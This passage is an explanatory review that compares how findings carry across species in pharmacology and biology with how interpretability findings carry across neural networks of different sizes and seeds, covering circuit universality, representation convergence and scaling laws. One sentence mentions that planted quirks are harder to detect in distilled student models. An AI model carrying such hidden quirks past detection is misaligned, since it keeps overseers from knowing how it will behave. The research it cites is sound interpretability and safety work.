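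The 47% is probably too high for genes in general, because Kachroo and colleagues tested only essential genes with exactly one counterpart in each species. The human proteins also only had to keep yeast alive in a dish, and a protein can do that and still respond to a drug differently from the yeast protein it replaced.

### Mouse and human brain cells

In *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex* (2019), Hodge, Bakken and colleagues measured gene activity in 15,928 cell nuclei from one region of the human cortex, sorted them into 75 types, and matched these with cells from the mouse cortex. Every major class of cell had a counterpart, although the human cortex has more than a thousand times as many neurons. But at the finest level, only seven types corresponded one to one.

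Hodge and colleagues compared the activity of 14,553 orthologs across 37 matched cell types or groups of types, and two thirds of the genes differed clearly in at least one. Because a difference in any one of the 37 was enough to count, this figure overstates how different any particular cell type is. In one type of inhibitory neuron, the activity of 18% of genes differed more than tenfold.

Some of the gene families that matter most for drugs, including ion channels and receptors for chemical signals, were among the most divergent. Six of nine serotonin receptor genes were in the most divergent tenth of all genes. Researchers use one of them, HTR3A, as a marker for a certain class of mouse neuron, but the corresponding human neurons don't express it. A drug that acts on this receptor would therefore affect different cells in the two species, even if it bound equally well to both versions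 of the receptor.

The comparison was not perfectly matched. The mice were young adults, the human donors were older, and the samples came from different parts of the cortex. Hodge and colleagues argue that differences between regions of the mouse cortex are small compared with those between species. They also measured RNA, which cells use to make proteins, rather than the proteins themselves.

Other work suggests that genes typical of microglia, the brain's immune cells, differ more between people and mice than genes typical of neurons. *Evolutionary conservation and divergence of the human brain transcriptome* (2021) groups genes that are active together and scores how far each group differs between the two species. Microglial groups averaged 4.8, neuronal groups 1.4, and groups not tied to any cell type 1.1. This last set included genes for making proteins and producing energy. Microglia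 may also differ more in disease. *Conserved Cell-Type-Specific Transcriptomic Networks and Regulatory Programs Underlie Alcohol Dependence* (2026) found a group of microglia that came almost entirely from people with alcohol use disorder and had no counterpart in the mice.

### Which predictions conservation supports

Few studies directly test whether a conserved pathway predicts the response to a drug, and recent attempts to predict cell responses across species have had poor results. *scArchon* (2026) compares computer models that predict how cells respond to a treatment. When the models were trained on the response to endotoxin in three species and tested on a fourth, they did poorly, and a simple linear model was among the best. They also did poorly at predicting how human T cells respond to interferon, an antiviral signal, from the response of mouse T cells.

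Pathways may carry over better than single genes do. *Across preclinical and clinical platforms, approved and investigational psychiatric drugs share pathways* (2026) compares drugs by pathway and finds that approved drugs have much in common with those still under study. That may help researchers connect results in animals with results in patients. But if both groups act on the same pathways, researchers can't tell from the pathway alone which unapproved drugs will work.

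Shared genes and pathways are good evidence that a basic process inside the cell, such as making sterols or producing energy, works in much the same way in an animal and a person. They are weaker evidence about where a receptor is active, and weaker still about responses that involve many kinds of cell, such as inflammation after an injury. Drugs are meant to change the health of a whole patient, so similarity inside the cell is seldom enough to predict how a patient will respond.

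The first statin, compactin, acts on the sterol pathway, where nearly every human gene works in yeast. It blocks an enzyme that both rats and people use to make cholesterol. In the 1970s the biochemist Akira Endo found that compactin blocked the enzyme in rat liver extracts but did not lower cholesterol in living rats, largely because their livers responded by making much more of the enzyme. The drug did lower cholesterol in hens, dogs and monkeys, and later in patients.

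## When two networks have the same mechanism

Mice and people inherited many of their similarities, but separately trained networks have no common ancestor. If two of them develop an induction head, it is probably because they have the same training data, training objective or design.

Octopuses and people evolved their eyes separately, and both have a lens that focuses light on a retina. Biologists call this convergence. But human nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot. An octopus's fibres leave from the back, so it has no blind spot. Someone who knew only human eyes could have predicted the octopus's lens, because it is hard to form a bright, sharp image without one, but would have wrongly expected a blind spot.

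### Networks that have ancestors

A fine-tuned network has an ancestor, the model it was tuned from. A researcher who knows what a particular head did in the original model has good reason to expect the same head to do much the same job in the fine-tuned version, since Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This expectation weakens as fine-tuning gets longer.

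A distilled model usually learns its teacher's behaviour without inheriting its parameters. We can predict that it will behave like its teacher, but it may produce that behaviour through a different mechanism. This may be part of why Szablewski and colleagues found planted quirks harder to detect in student models. If developers make the student by cutting parts out of the teacher, it also inherits parameters, and the prediction can be more specific.

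Convergence supports predictions only about what the shared data, objective and design determine. Separately trained networks should all learn the same way to do a task if these allow only one good way, but may differ if they allow several. Even when there is only one good way, we can predict only that some attention head will do the job, not which one. A small research network and a frontier model are seldom related by descent, so carrying a finding from one to the other usually depends on convergence.

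### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott proposes five ways circuits in two networks may correspond. The table applies them to an induction head in the six-layer Pythia-14M and a candidate counterpart in the 24-layer Pythia-410M.

| Correspondence | What would count as a match for these two heads | Evidence on induction heads in general |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Disabling either head makes its network worse at repeating earlier text | Heads that fit the definition appear in models of many sizes |
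| Position | The heads sit at a similar relative depth, such as layer 4 of 6 and layer 16 of 24 | Relative depth tends to be similar |
| Development | The heads appear after a similar amount of training | They tend to appear at similar points |
| Relations to other parts | Both heads use what a previous-token head wrote in an earlier layer | They match, by definition |
| Place in weight space | The heads' parameters lie in corresponding regions | No known study |

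The last entry comes from Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, which acknowledges that such a study may exist. Location in weight space is also the hardest correspondence to define. Swapping two attention heads within a layer, along with all their parameters, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing what it computes. Networks of different sizes don't have the same number of parameters, so someone first has to decide which regions of their weight spaces correspond.

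Trott considers function the only correspondence two circuits probably need, and treats the others as further grounds for confidence. This standard is reasonable for deciding whether two circuits do the same job, but too lenient for carrying over an explanation of how they do it, because disabling two quite different copying mechanisms could cause the same loss. Matching relations to other parts are better evidence of a shared mechanism. For induction heads, though, this match comes partly from the definition, because researchers would not call a head an induction head if it copied text without help from a previous-token head.

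### Thirty-six networks compared

Trott tested development and position on previous-token heads, which are simple enough to appear even in very small networks. The test used nine random seeds at each of the four Pythia sizes. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting parameters. Trott gave each network sentences from ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and scored every head by the average attention it paid to the preceding token:

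score = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] ÷ (n − 1)

Here A(i, j) is the weight the head puts on token j when processing token i, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. A head that always attended only to the preceding token would score 1.

At all four sizes, the highest score of any head in the network rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the networks explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between two networks' curves was 0.99 for networks of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. Larger networks developed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and their best heads scored higher.

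The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14M networks, the strongest heads usually formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, attention to the preceding token showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was generally weaker in later ones. Someone who had studied only the 14M networks could have predicted roughly when such a head would appear in a 410M network, but would still have had to search for it.

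The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and then level off will be strongly correlated, even if they differ in detail. Trott also measured only where the heads attend and disabled none of them, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads play the same part in each network's predictions. The networks also shared their data and basic design, which made them more likely to converge.

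### The clock and the pizza

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Modular addition, in which numbers add like hours on a clock, is a hard test of this hypothesis. The task is fully understood and many networks perform it perfectly, but researchers disagree about whether those networks all do it the same way.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two algorithms that such networks learn. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock each number is 30° from the next, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The right answer to 10 + 3 is 1, which is at 30°.

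The clock algorithm adds the angles: 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. The network stores each angle A as the pair (cos A, sin A), so it has to multiply to add them:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, so the answer is 1.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The points for 10 and 3 are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and their midpoint is about (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling this gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°, which doubles to 390°, or 30° again. All the pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, inside two opposite slices of the pizza. The network can roughly double the angle using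 only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

If C is the angle of a possible answer, the two algorithms give it these scores:

clock score = cos(A + B − C)

pizza score = |cos((A − B) ÷ 2)| × cos(A + B − C)

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the pizza score also depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The right answer scores 0.97 for 0 + 1 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The numbers 2 and 8 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer to 2 + 8 scores zero. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. A pizza network that worked with 59 numbers got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left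 it three.

The balance between attention and the network's other layers largely determined which algorithm emerged. Attention can multiply one input by another, as the clock algorithm requires. Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with a fixed version that gives every position the same weight. Networks with mostly ordinary attention learned clocks and those with mostly fixed attention learned pizzas, with a fairly sharp switch in between. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to switch to clocks. Some networks may have combined the two algorithms. The two algorithms don't describe most of the networks, because only 34% of those with one layer, and 6 to 12% of deeper ones, arranged their numbers in clean circles.

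### Whether the two algorithms are really one

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different circuits. They examined groups of neurons instead of single neurons, in hundreds of newly trained networks and in two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both supposed clocks and supposed pizzas, the inputs to a group of neurons formed the same flat disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm uses. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

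In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that all these networks follow one general plan, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. If a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, although neither remainder alone is enough to identify it. Each circle in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several circles together identify the right one. If the proposal is correct, the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and it did in the networks they trained.

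Two networks can follow the same general plan and still fail on different inputs. When Zhong and colleagues left each network only one circle, the pizza network got a sum wrong whenever the two numbers were certain distances apart, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. Knowing the general plan may be enough to decide what kind of algorithm to look for in a new network, but it doesn't predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

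### Networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. For example, the elements might be the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four seeds each. They concluded that every network used the same method. It represents each of the two input shuffles as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the matrices, and finds the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. Each group has several suitable sets of matrices, called its irreducible representations. The simplest replaces a shuffle with +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. This set is easy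 to learn but can't distinguish between the 60 shuffles that share a value, so a network also needs at least one richer set.

In 50 further runs on the five-card task, which differed only in their seeds, the networks varied in which sets they learned, how many they learned, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks draw on one family of circuits, but each network's selection from that family is somewhat arbitrary. Strong universality, in which all the networks learn the same circuits, did not hold even though the task and design were identical.

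Researchers have also disputed the shared method. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) analyzed networks trained on the same five-card task and found an algorithm that breaks the group into subgroups. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports that later work has reconciled the two descriptions. But two careful teams had described similar small networks so differently that a reader could have mistaken their disagreement for a difference between the networks.

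Jeong and colleagues also showed that when several solutions are equally good, a small difference at the start can settle which one a network learns. They calculated from the task alone that either of two equally small sets of directions would be enough to represent the five-card shuffles. All 20 of their ordinary runs favoured the same set. A random start puts about 13% of the network's initial representation in each set. When they raised the other set's share to 15%, three of ten runs ended up with it, and at 18% all ten did. Models that descend from the same parent start from the same parameters, so they are more likely to share such arbitrary details than models that merely converge. The calculation works only for tasks with this mathematical structure, and language has no known equivalent.

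### Convergence in large models

Broader evidence for convergence comes from large models built for different purposes. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even if one model learns from images and another from text. They argued that images and text come from the same world, so better models of either should converge on a common model of that world.

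In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) retested this on 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 images with matching text. They found that size alone inflates the usual similarity scores. Wide models look alike by chance when there are few examples, and deep models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the texts so that the texts no longer matched the images, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

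The correction greatly weakened the trend in scores that compare the overall arrangement of the examples. The correlation between one common score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours for each example. Better language models matched the other model more closely on which examples belong close together, but not on the distances between them.

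*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the study drew the shortest network of links that joins all the examples, then counted the links that each pair of models shared. All 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and more capable models generally shared more. Agreement fell steeply when the lengths of the links also had to match. When a 1% difference in length cut a link's weight to about a third, less than 6% of the original agreement remained. Any strict rule lowers the score, but larger models' advantage also shrank, which suggests that the distances themselves are not converging much.

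These results concern whole representations, not individual features. Two models could both place a photograph of a cat near one of a dog and still represent cats by different features. The hypothesis also gives only limited support to research on small networks. If representations converge as models improve, the smallest models should be the least alike, so a feature shared by two frontier models may be missing from a toy model.

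### Similar representations and different computations

Even a close match between representations doesn't show that two networks compute the same function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer networks without ReLU and found that networks with matching representations can compute different functions, and that networks computing the same function can have different representations.

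Suppose one network multiplies its input by 2, stores the result, and then multiplies that by 3. A second network does the same with 6 and 1. Both turn 5 into 30, but the first stores 10 and the second stores 30. A third network multiplies by 2 and then by −3. Given 5, it stores 10 like the first network but outputs −30.

Braun and colleagues also found that networks have much less of this freedom if they must keep working when noise disturbs their parameters. Such networks have to use representations suited to the task. If ordinary training favours robust solutions, similar representations would be better evidence of similar computations than the small example suggests.

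Two other papers, both from 2026, look for conditions under which the inference is safe. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats similar representations as a substitute for similar circuits under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change to a circuit causes no more than a proportionate change in the representation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that, under a stricter definition of similarity, two similar representations are equally useful for every task that depends only on the input. This guarantee covers what someone could extract from the representations, but not what the rest of each network does with them. For example, the networks that turn 5 into 30 and −30 have identical representations and differ only in the next step.

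## Scaling drug doses by body size

A person is thousands of times heavier than a mouse, so even if a drug acts in exactly the same way in both, researchers still have to work out the human dose. Some properties of neural networks also follow power laws as the networks grow, but scaling is a much older problem in biology, and its failures there are better documented.

### Clearance and body weight

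Clearance is the volume of blood that the body frees of a drug per unit of time. If a drug's clearance is 100 mL/min, the body removes in each minute as much of the drug as 100 mL of blood contains. Clearance determines exposure, which is the drug's concentration in the blood added up over time:

exposure = dose ÷ clearance

A person whose clearance is 400 times a mouse's therefore needs 400 times the mouse's dose to get the same exposure.

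Allometric scaling predicts how a biological quantity changes with body size by a power law. For clearance (CL) and body weight (W), the law is

CL = a × W^b

where researchers estimate a and b from animals. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope b:

log CL = log a + b × log W

Researchers usually measure clearance in three or four species, plot the results on logarithmic axes, fit a line and extend it to human body weight.

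A 70 kg person weighs 3,500 times as much as a 20 g mouse. Suppose that 10 mg/kg, or 0.2 mg in total, is the right dose for the mouse. The human dose then depends heavily on b:

| Exponent b | Human clearance ÷ mouse clearance | Human dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in proportion to weight) | 3,500 | 700 mg |
| 0.75 | 455 | 91 mg |
| 0.67 | 237 | 47 mg |

A dose scaled in proportion to weight is nearly eight times too high if the correct exponent is 0.75, and nearly 15 times too high if it is 0.67.

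### The dispute over the exponent

The organs and enzymes that remove drugs scale roughly with metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses per unit of time. Metabolic rate rises more slowly than weight. Biologists have two main explanations for this, and *A Gentle Introduction to Scaling Laws in Biological Systems* (Ribeiro and Pereira, 2021) derives both.

The older explanation is that animals lose heat through their surface. If an animal became ten times as long without changing shape, its weight would rise 1,000-fold but its surface area only 100-fold. If its heat production rose in proportion to its weight, it would overheat, so metabolic rate should scale with surface area, which gives an exponent of 2/3, or about 0.67. But in the 1930s Max Kleiber measured an exponent close to 0.75.

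In the 1990s Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist explained the exponent of 0.75 by the way blood vessels branch. They assumed that capillaries are the same size in every mammal and that evolution has minimised the energy wasted in pumping blood. In their model, every vessel splits into n smaller ones.

1. Blood flows most easily if the branches together have the same cross-section as the vessel they come from, so each branch has n^(−1/2) times its radius.
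2. The vessels at every level have to serve the whole body, so each branch has n^(−1/3) times the length.
3. In a large network, each extra level of branching then multiplies the number of capillaries by n and the volume of blood by n^(4/3).
4. Blood volume is proportional to body weight, so the number of capillaries, and with it the metabolic rate, rises as weight to the power 3/4.

If every vessel splits in two, three extra levels give eight times as many capillaries but need 16 times as much blood. An animal 16 times as heavy therefore has only eight times the metabolic rate. The theory correctly predicts several other quantities, including heart rate, but Ribeiro and Pereira note that nobody has confirmed its prediction about the number of capillaries.

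The measurements don't settle which exponent is right either. *Physiologically Constrained Deep Learning in Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) cites a reanalysis of 619 mammal species that favours 2/3. Another analysis found that 2/3 fits mammals under 10 kg better and 3/4 fits larger ones better. If so, no single exponent applies from mouse to human.

The exponents for drug clearance matter more to drug developers than the exponent for metabolic rate. In *Allometric scaling of xenobiotic clearance*, Hu and Hayton (2001) examined 115 drugs and other foreign compounds. Clearance did not correlate with body weight for 24 of them, although some correlations may have gone undetected because a compound could have data from as few as three species. The exponents of the other 91 averaged 0.74, so 0.75 is a reasonable first guess, but the average is a poor guide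 to any particular drug.

The choice of exponent also matters less when the animal is larger. Scaling from a mouse to a person with an exponent of 0.75 gives 1.9 times the clearance that 0.67 does. Scaling from a 5 kg monkey gives only about 24% more.

### Choosing the first human dose

Regulators can avoid the dispute by choosing the safer exponent. The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) uses 0.67 because it gives a lower starting dose than 0.75, although the guidance acknowledges that 0.75 better fits the highest tolerated doses of cancer drugs.

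Developers find the highest dose in mg/kg that does no significant harm in each species, then divide it by 12.3 for mice, 6.2 for rats, 3.1 for most monkeys and 1.8 for dogs. (The mouse figure is lower than 15 mainly because the FDA assumes a 60 kg person and uses rounded surface areas.) They take the lowest result, unless they know another species is more relevant, and normally divide it by a safety factor of 10.

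*Beyond Body Weight* (Mallillin, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the highest harmless doses are 100 mg/kg in mice, 50 in rats, 20 in dogs and 15 in monkeys. For a 70 kg person, the mouse and rat results both give a starting dose of 57 mg, the dog result 76 mg and the monkey result 34 mg. The trial would start at or below the lowest of these, 34 mg.

The safety factor covers much more than errors in the exponent. People may be more sensitive to the drug than animals are, or absorb more of it, and animals can't report symptoms such as headaches. The FDA describes 10 as a historically accepted value and advises a larger factor if, for instance, the harm in animals was irreversible or came without warning.

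### A line through four animals

Mallillin and colleagues also made up an example to show how a good fit can mislead. An imaginary drug has a clearance of 0.70 mL/min in a 25 g mouse, 6.25 in a 250 g rat, 15 in a 5 kg monkey and 40 in a 10 kg dog. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.60 and an R² of 0.94, and it predicts a clearance of 110 mL/min in a 70 kg person. But they give a 95% prediction interval of roughly 6 to 1,970 mL/min, and the standard formula gives an even wider one for the same four points, about 4 to 2,900. If the person's true clearance were 6 mL/min, a dose based on the prediction would produce 18 times the intended exposure.

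R² is high mainly because the dog weighs 400 times as much as the mouse. Over such a range, almost anything that grows with body size will lie fairly close to a line. The individual animals don't fit especially well. The rat's clearance is about 70% above the line, and the monkey's is a third below it.

The uncertainty grows further when researchers extend the line beyond the data. A small error in the slope hardly matters near the middle of the data but has a large effect at 70 kg, seven times the weight of the heaviest animal. Four points also give little information about how much species scatter around the line, so the interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, compared with about two in a large sample.

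A simple check is to leave out one species at a time and fit the line again:

| Species left out | Exponent b | Predicted human clearance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 110 mL/min |
| Mouse | 0.44 | 70 mL/min |
| Rat | 0.64 | 108 mL/min |
| Monkey | 0.66 | 169 mL/min |
| Dog | 0.56 | 85 mL/min |

The monkey matters most here, so a researcher would want to know whether monkeys break down this drug in an unusual way. Leaving out the dog, the heaviest animal, also tests extrapolation directly. The line through the mouse, rat and monkey predicts a clearance of 28 mL/min in the dog, but the actual clearance is 40 mL/min. Even a line that accurately predicts clearance in each omitted animal can give the wrong value for people if people differ from all four animals.

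Scaling has had mixed results with real drugs. Mahmood (2021), in *Interspecies Scaling of Antibody–Drug Conjugates (ADC) for the Prediction of Human Clearance*, studied antibodies that carry a toxic drug, mostly for treating cancer. Lines fitted to data from mice, rats and monkeys predicted human clearance to within a factor of two in nine of ten cases. Lines fitted to only mice and rats, which have to extend much further to reach human body size, did so in three of seven. Mallillin and colleagues warn that such successes are more likely to be published than failures. Tang and Mayersohn (2011), in *Controversies in allometric scaling for predicting human drug clearance*, argue that predicting human clearance from three or four species has involved fundamental statistical errors from the start.

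### Physiological time

Bodily processes tend to run faster in smaller animals. A hamster's heart beats about 450 times a minute and an elephant's about 30. In mammals generally, heart rate scales with weight to the power −1/4, and the time blood takes to circulate scales with weight to the power 1/4. Physiological time is a scale based on this pattern, used to compare species at the same biological stage instead of after the same number of hours. A person weighs about 3,500 times as much as a mouse, so the conversion factor between them is 3,500^0.25, or about 7.7. One hour in the mouse therefore corresponds to nearly eight in the person.

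The same factor follows from the scaling of drugs. The average time that a drug molecule stays in the body is

mean residence time = volume of distribution ÷ clearance

where the volume of distribution measures how widely the drug spreads through the body. This volume rises roughly in proportion to weight. If clearance rises as W^0.75, the residence time rises as W^0.25.

Mallillin and colleagues describe how researchers use this to predict the whole course of a drug's concentration. In another constructed example, the mean residence time is 17 minutes in a mouse, 20 in a rat, 32 in a monkey and 39 in a dog. The four concentration curves look quite different when time is plotted in minutes. They nearly coincide when the researcher measures time in multiples of each animal's mean residence time and divides each concentration by the dose per unit of volume. The researcher then uses the predicted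 human clearance and volume to convert the shared curve back to hours.

The method fails if the curves have different shapes. Phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, saturates the enzymes that break it down, so a small increase in dose can cause a very large rise in concentration. Changing the time scale can't correct for this. A slow injury also may not develop in proportion to heart rate, so a harmless month in mice isn't necessarily equivalent to eight harmless months in people.

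### Correction rules

Mahmood and a colleague, Balian, introduced the rule of exponents in the 1990s to improve predictions of clearance. It uses the slope of the fitted line to choose a correction:

| Exponent b | Correction |
|---|---|
| About 0.55 to 0.70 | None |
| 0.71 to 1.0 | Multiply each animal's clearance by its species' maximum lifespan, fit the line, and divide the human prediction by the human lifespan |
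| Above 1.0 | Do the same with brain weight |

Both corrections lower the prediction, because people live longer and have larger brains than their weight would predict. The size of the reduction does not depend on the drug. A line fitted to the lifespans Mahmood uses for the mouse, rat and monkey (3, 4.4 and 18 years) predicts 44 years for a 70 kg animal. Mahmood's figure for people is 93.4 years, so the lifespan correction multiplies every prediction by 44 ÷ 93.4, or 0.47. The brain-weight correction multiplies them by 0.67.

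The prediction therefore jumps at the cut-offs. An exponent of 0.70 leaves it unchanged, but an exponent of 0.71 reduces it by more than half, and one just above 1.0 reduces it by only a third. Leaving out a single species can easily move an exponent across a cut-off.

Mahmood accepts that the rule "has no physiological or biological meaning" and defends it on the grounds that it works. But the lifespan correction made predictions worse for all six antibody–drug conjugates whose exponents required it. *Prediction of human drug clearance using a single-species, fixed-exponent allometric approach* (2009) also found that it systematically underestimated human clearance, and got its best results using only monkey data and a fixed exponent of 0.67.

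### From corrections to models of organs

A correction can remove a bias that many drugs share, but it can't account for an enzyme that works differently in one species. A common model of the liver shows when this matters. If Q is the blood flow through the liver and E is the clearance its enzymes could achieve with unlimited blood, then

liver clearance = Q × E ÷ (Q + E)

In a person, Q is about 1,500 mL/min. If E is 15,000, the liver clears 1,364 mL/min, and doubling the enzyme activity raises clearance by only 5%, because the liver already removes the drug almost as fast as the blood delivers it. If E is 100, the liver clears 94 mL/min, and doubling the enzyme activity raises clearance by 88%. Blood flow changes fairly regularly with size, so body weight should predict the first drug's clearance much better than the second's. Allometric scaling also tends to work well for drugs that the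 kidneys simply filter out, such as the antibiotic gentamicin.

For drugs that depend on particular enzymes or transporters, researchers can build a physiologically based pharmacokinetic model, which represents the organs and the blood flowing between them. The change in the amount of drug in each organ equals what flows in minus what flows out and what the organ eliminates. The researchers then replace the animal's values with human organ volumes, blood flows and enzyme activities, many of which they can measure in human cells.

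Mallillin and colleagues suggest starting with the simple line and moving to more detailed methods only if the drug's mechanism or the risk requires them. If two methods disagree by more than a factor of two, researchers should look for the cause instead of averaging the results. For example, dogs lack the enzyme NAT2, so they are a poor guide to any drug that people use this enzyme to eliminate.

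Adding detail to a model also adds uncertainty. Zhang and Xu point out that an organ model can have dozens of uncertain parameters, and that many combinations of values produce the same blood concentrations. Machine learning hasn't removed the need for such models. Systems that predict human clearance from a drug's chemical structure and laboratory data are typically wrong by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, about the same as allometric scaling, and they also fail outside the range of their training data.

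### Three ways a prediction can fail

A wrong exponent can make a prediction wrong. The closest example in the review by Mallillin and colleagues is benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug sold from 1980 until 1982, when it was withdrawn after deaths from liver damage, many among elderly patients. Its half-life, the time its blood concentration takes to halve, was under ten hours in rats and dogs, 20 to 30 hours in healthy young adults, and 100 hours or more in elderly people.

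Whether simple scaling could have anticipated the difference between animals and young adults depends on the animal, though Mallillin and colleagues write that it could not have. By the quarter-power rule, a half-life of five hours in a rat corresponds to about 20 hours in a person, while five hours in a dog corresponds to only eight. No rule based on weight would have predicted a half-life of 100 hours in an old person who weighed the same as a young one. Developers can find this kind of error by measuring the drug in volunteers' blood, if the volunteers include the kinds of people who will take it.

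In a 1993 trial of fialuridine, an antiviral drug for hepatitis B, five patients died and two needed liver transplants, although studies in several animal species had not revealed the danger. Mallillin and colleagues attribute the harm to a transporter, specific to humans, that carries the drug into mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. There the drug became part of the mitochondrial DNA. A perfect prediction of clearance would have given the right concentration in the blood but would not have shown what the drug would do in the liver. A larger safety factor might have helped, but the animal studies could not have shown how large it had to be, and even a 500-fold margin did not protect the volunteers who received TGN1412.

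BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down certain fatty molecules in the nervous system. Animals did not show the drug's harmful effect at the doses they tolerated, but in a 2016 trial that gave volunteers repeated, increasing doses, one died and others suffered severe brain damage. The drug apparently also acted on related enzymes. The injuries appeared only at doses higher than the drug should have needed to work, so the method for choosing a safe starting dose may have worked as intended. A more accurate scaling exponent would not have prevented the injuries, but raising the dose more slowly and first testing the drug against a wide range of related enzymes might have.

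## How network properties change with model size

Some properties of neural networks follow a curve as the networks grow, much as drug clearance does with body weight, but others cannot be predicted from any curve, just as the harm from fialuridine could not.

### Why a smooth loss curve can hide new mechanisms

The most regular of these properties is the loss, the average error in a network's predictions. A language model's error on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If developers train several sizes of one design well, the loss usually follows a power law with a floor:

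L(n) = L∞ + A × n^(−α)

Here n is the model's size and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Researchers estimate L∞, A and α from smaller models. If α is 0.3, a model ten times as large has half as much loss above L∞. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report that similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computation. They acknowledge that nobody knows why these laws hold and that no theory reliably predicts the exponents.

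The loss is an average over many predictions, so it can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, and that lacking the most common one adds 1 to the loss, lacking the second most common adds 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on. Suppose also that a model of size n has exactly the n most common skills. The missing skills then add 0.095 to the loss at size 10, 0.010 at size 100 and 0.0010 at size 1,000. Each tenfold increase in size cuts this part of the loss about tenfold, so it closely follows a power law even though each skill appears all at once. Simon and colleagues list this general type of explanation among several for real scaling laws.

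They also warn that most other large-scale statistics of networks follow no simple law, or seem to follow none until someone plots them against the right quantity.

### Training settings that work at every width

Before training a network, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. Testing many settings on a large model costs too much, so developers test them on a small one. But the best settings usually change with width, which in a transformer is the length of the residual stream. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports an experiment in which the best learning rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192.

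Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proposed a way to correct for this, called maximal update parameterization (μP). It rescales the initial weights and the learning rates so that each training step changes the network's activations by about the same amount at any width. The reasoning is simplest for a neuron that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

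1. The initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. In a network ten times as wide, the initial weights should therefore be √10, or about 3.2, times smaller.
2. Training changes the weights in directions that match the inputs, so the effects of the changes add up and grow as n. The learning rate should therefore be ten times smaller.

The embedding looks up the initial numbers for each token and doesn't sum across the width, so its learning rate can stay the same. The output layer's weights start ten times smaller, which forces the earlier layers to change more during training.

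Suppose a learning rate of 0.003 works best at a width of 256. For the usual training method, the rules that Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) set out in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* give these settings at a width of 2,560:

| Part of the network | Initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Unchanged | 0.003 |
| Hidden layers | 3.2 times smaller | 0.0003 |
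| Output layer | 10 times smaller | 0.0003 |

The full method also changes how attention heads calculate their weights.

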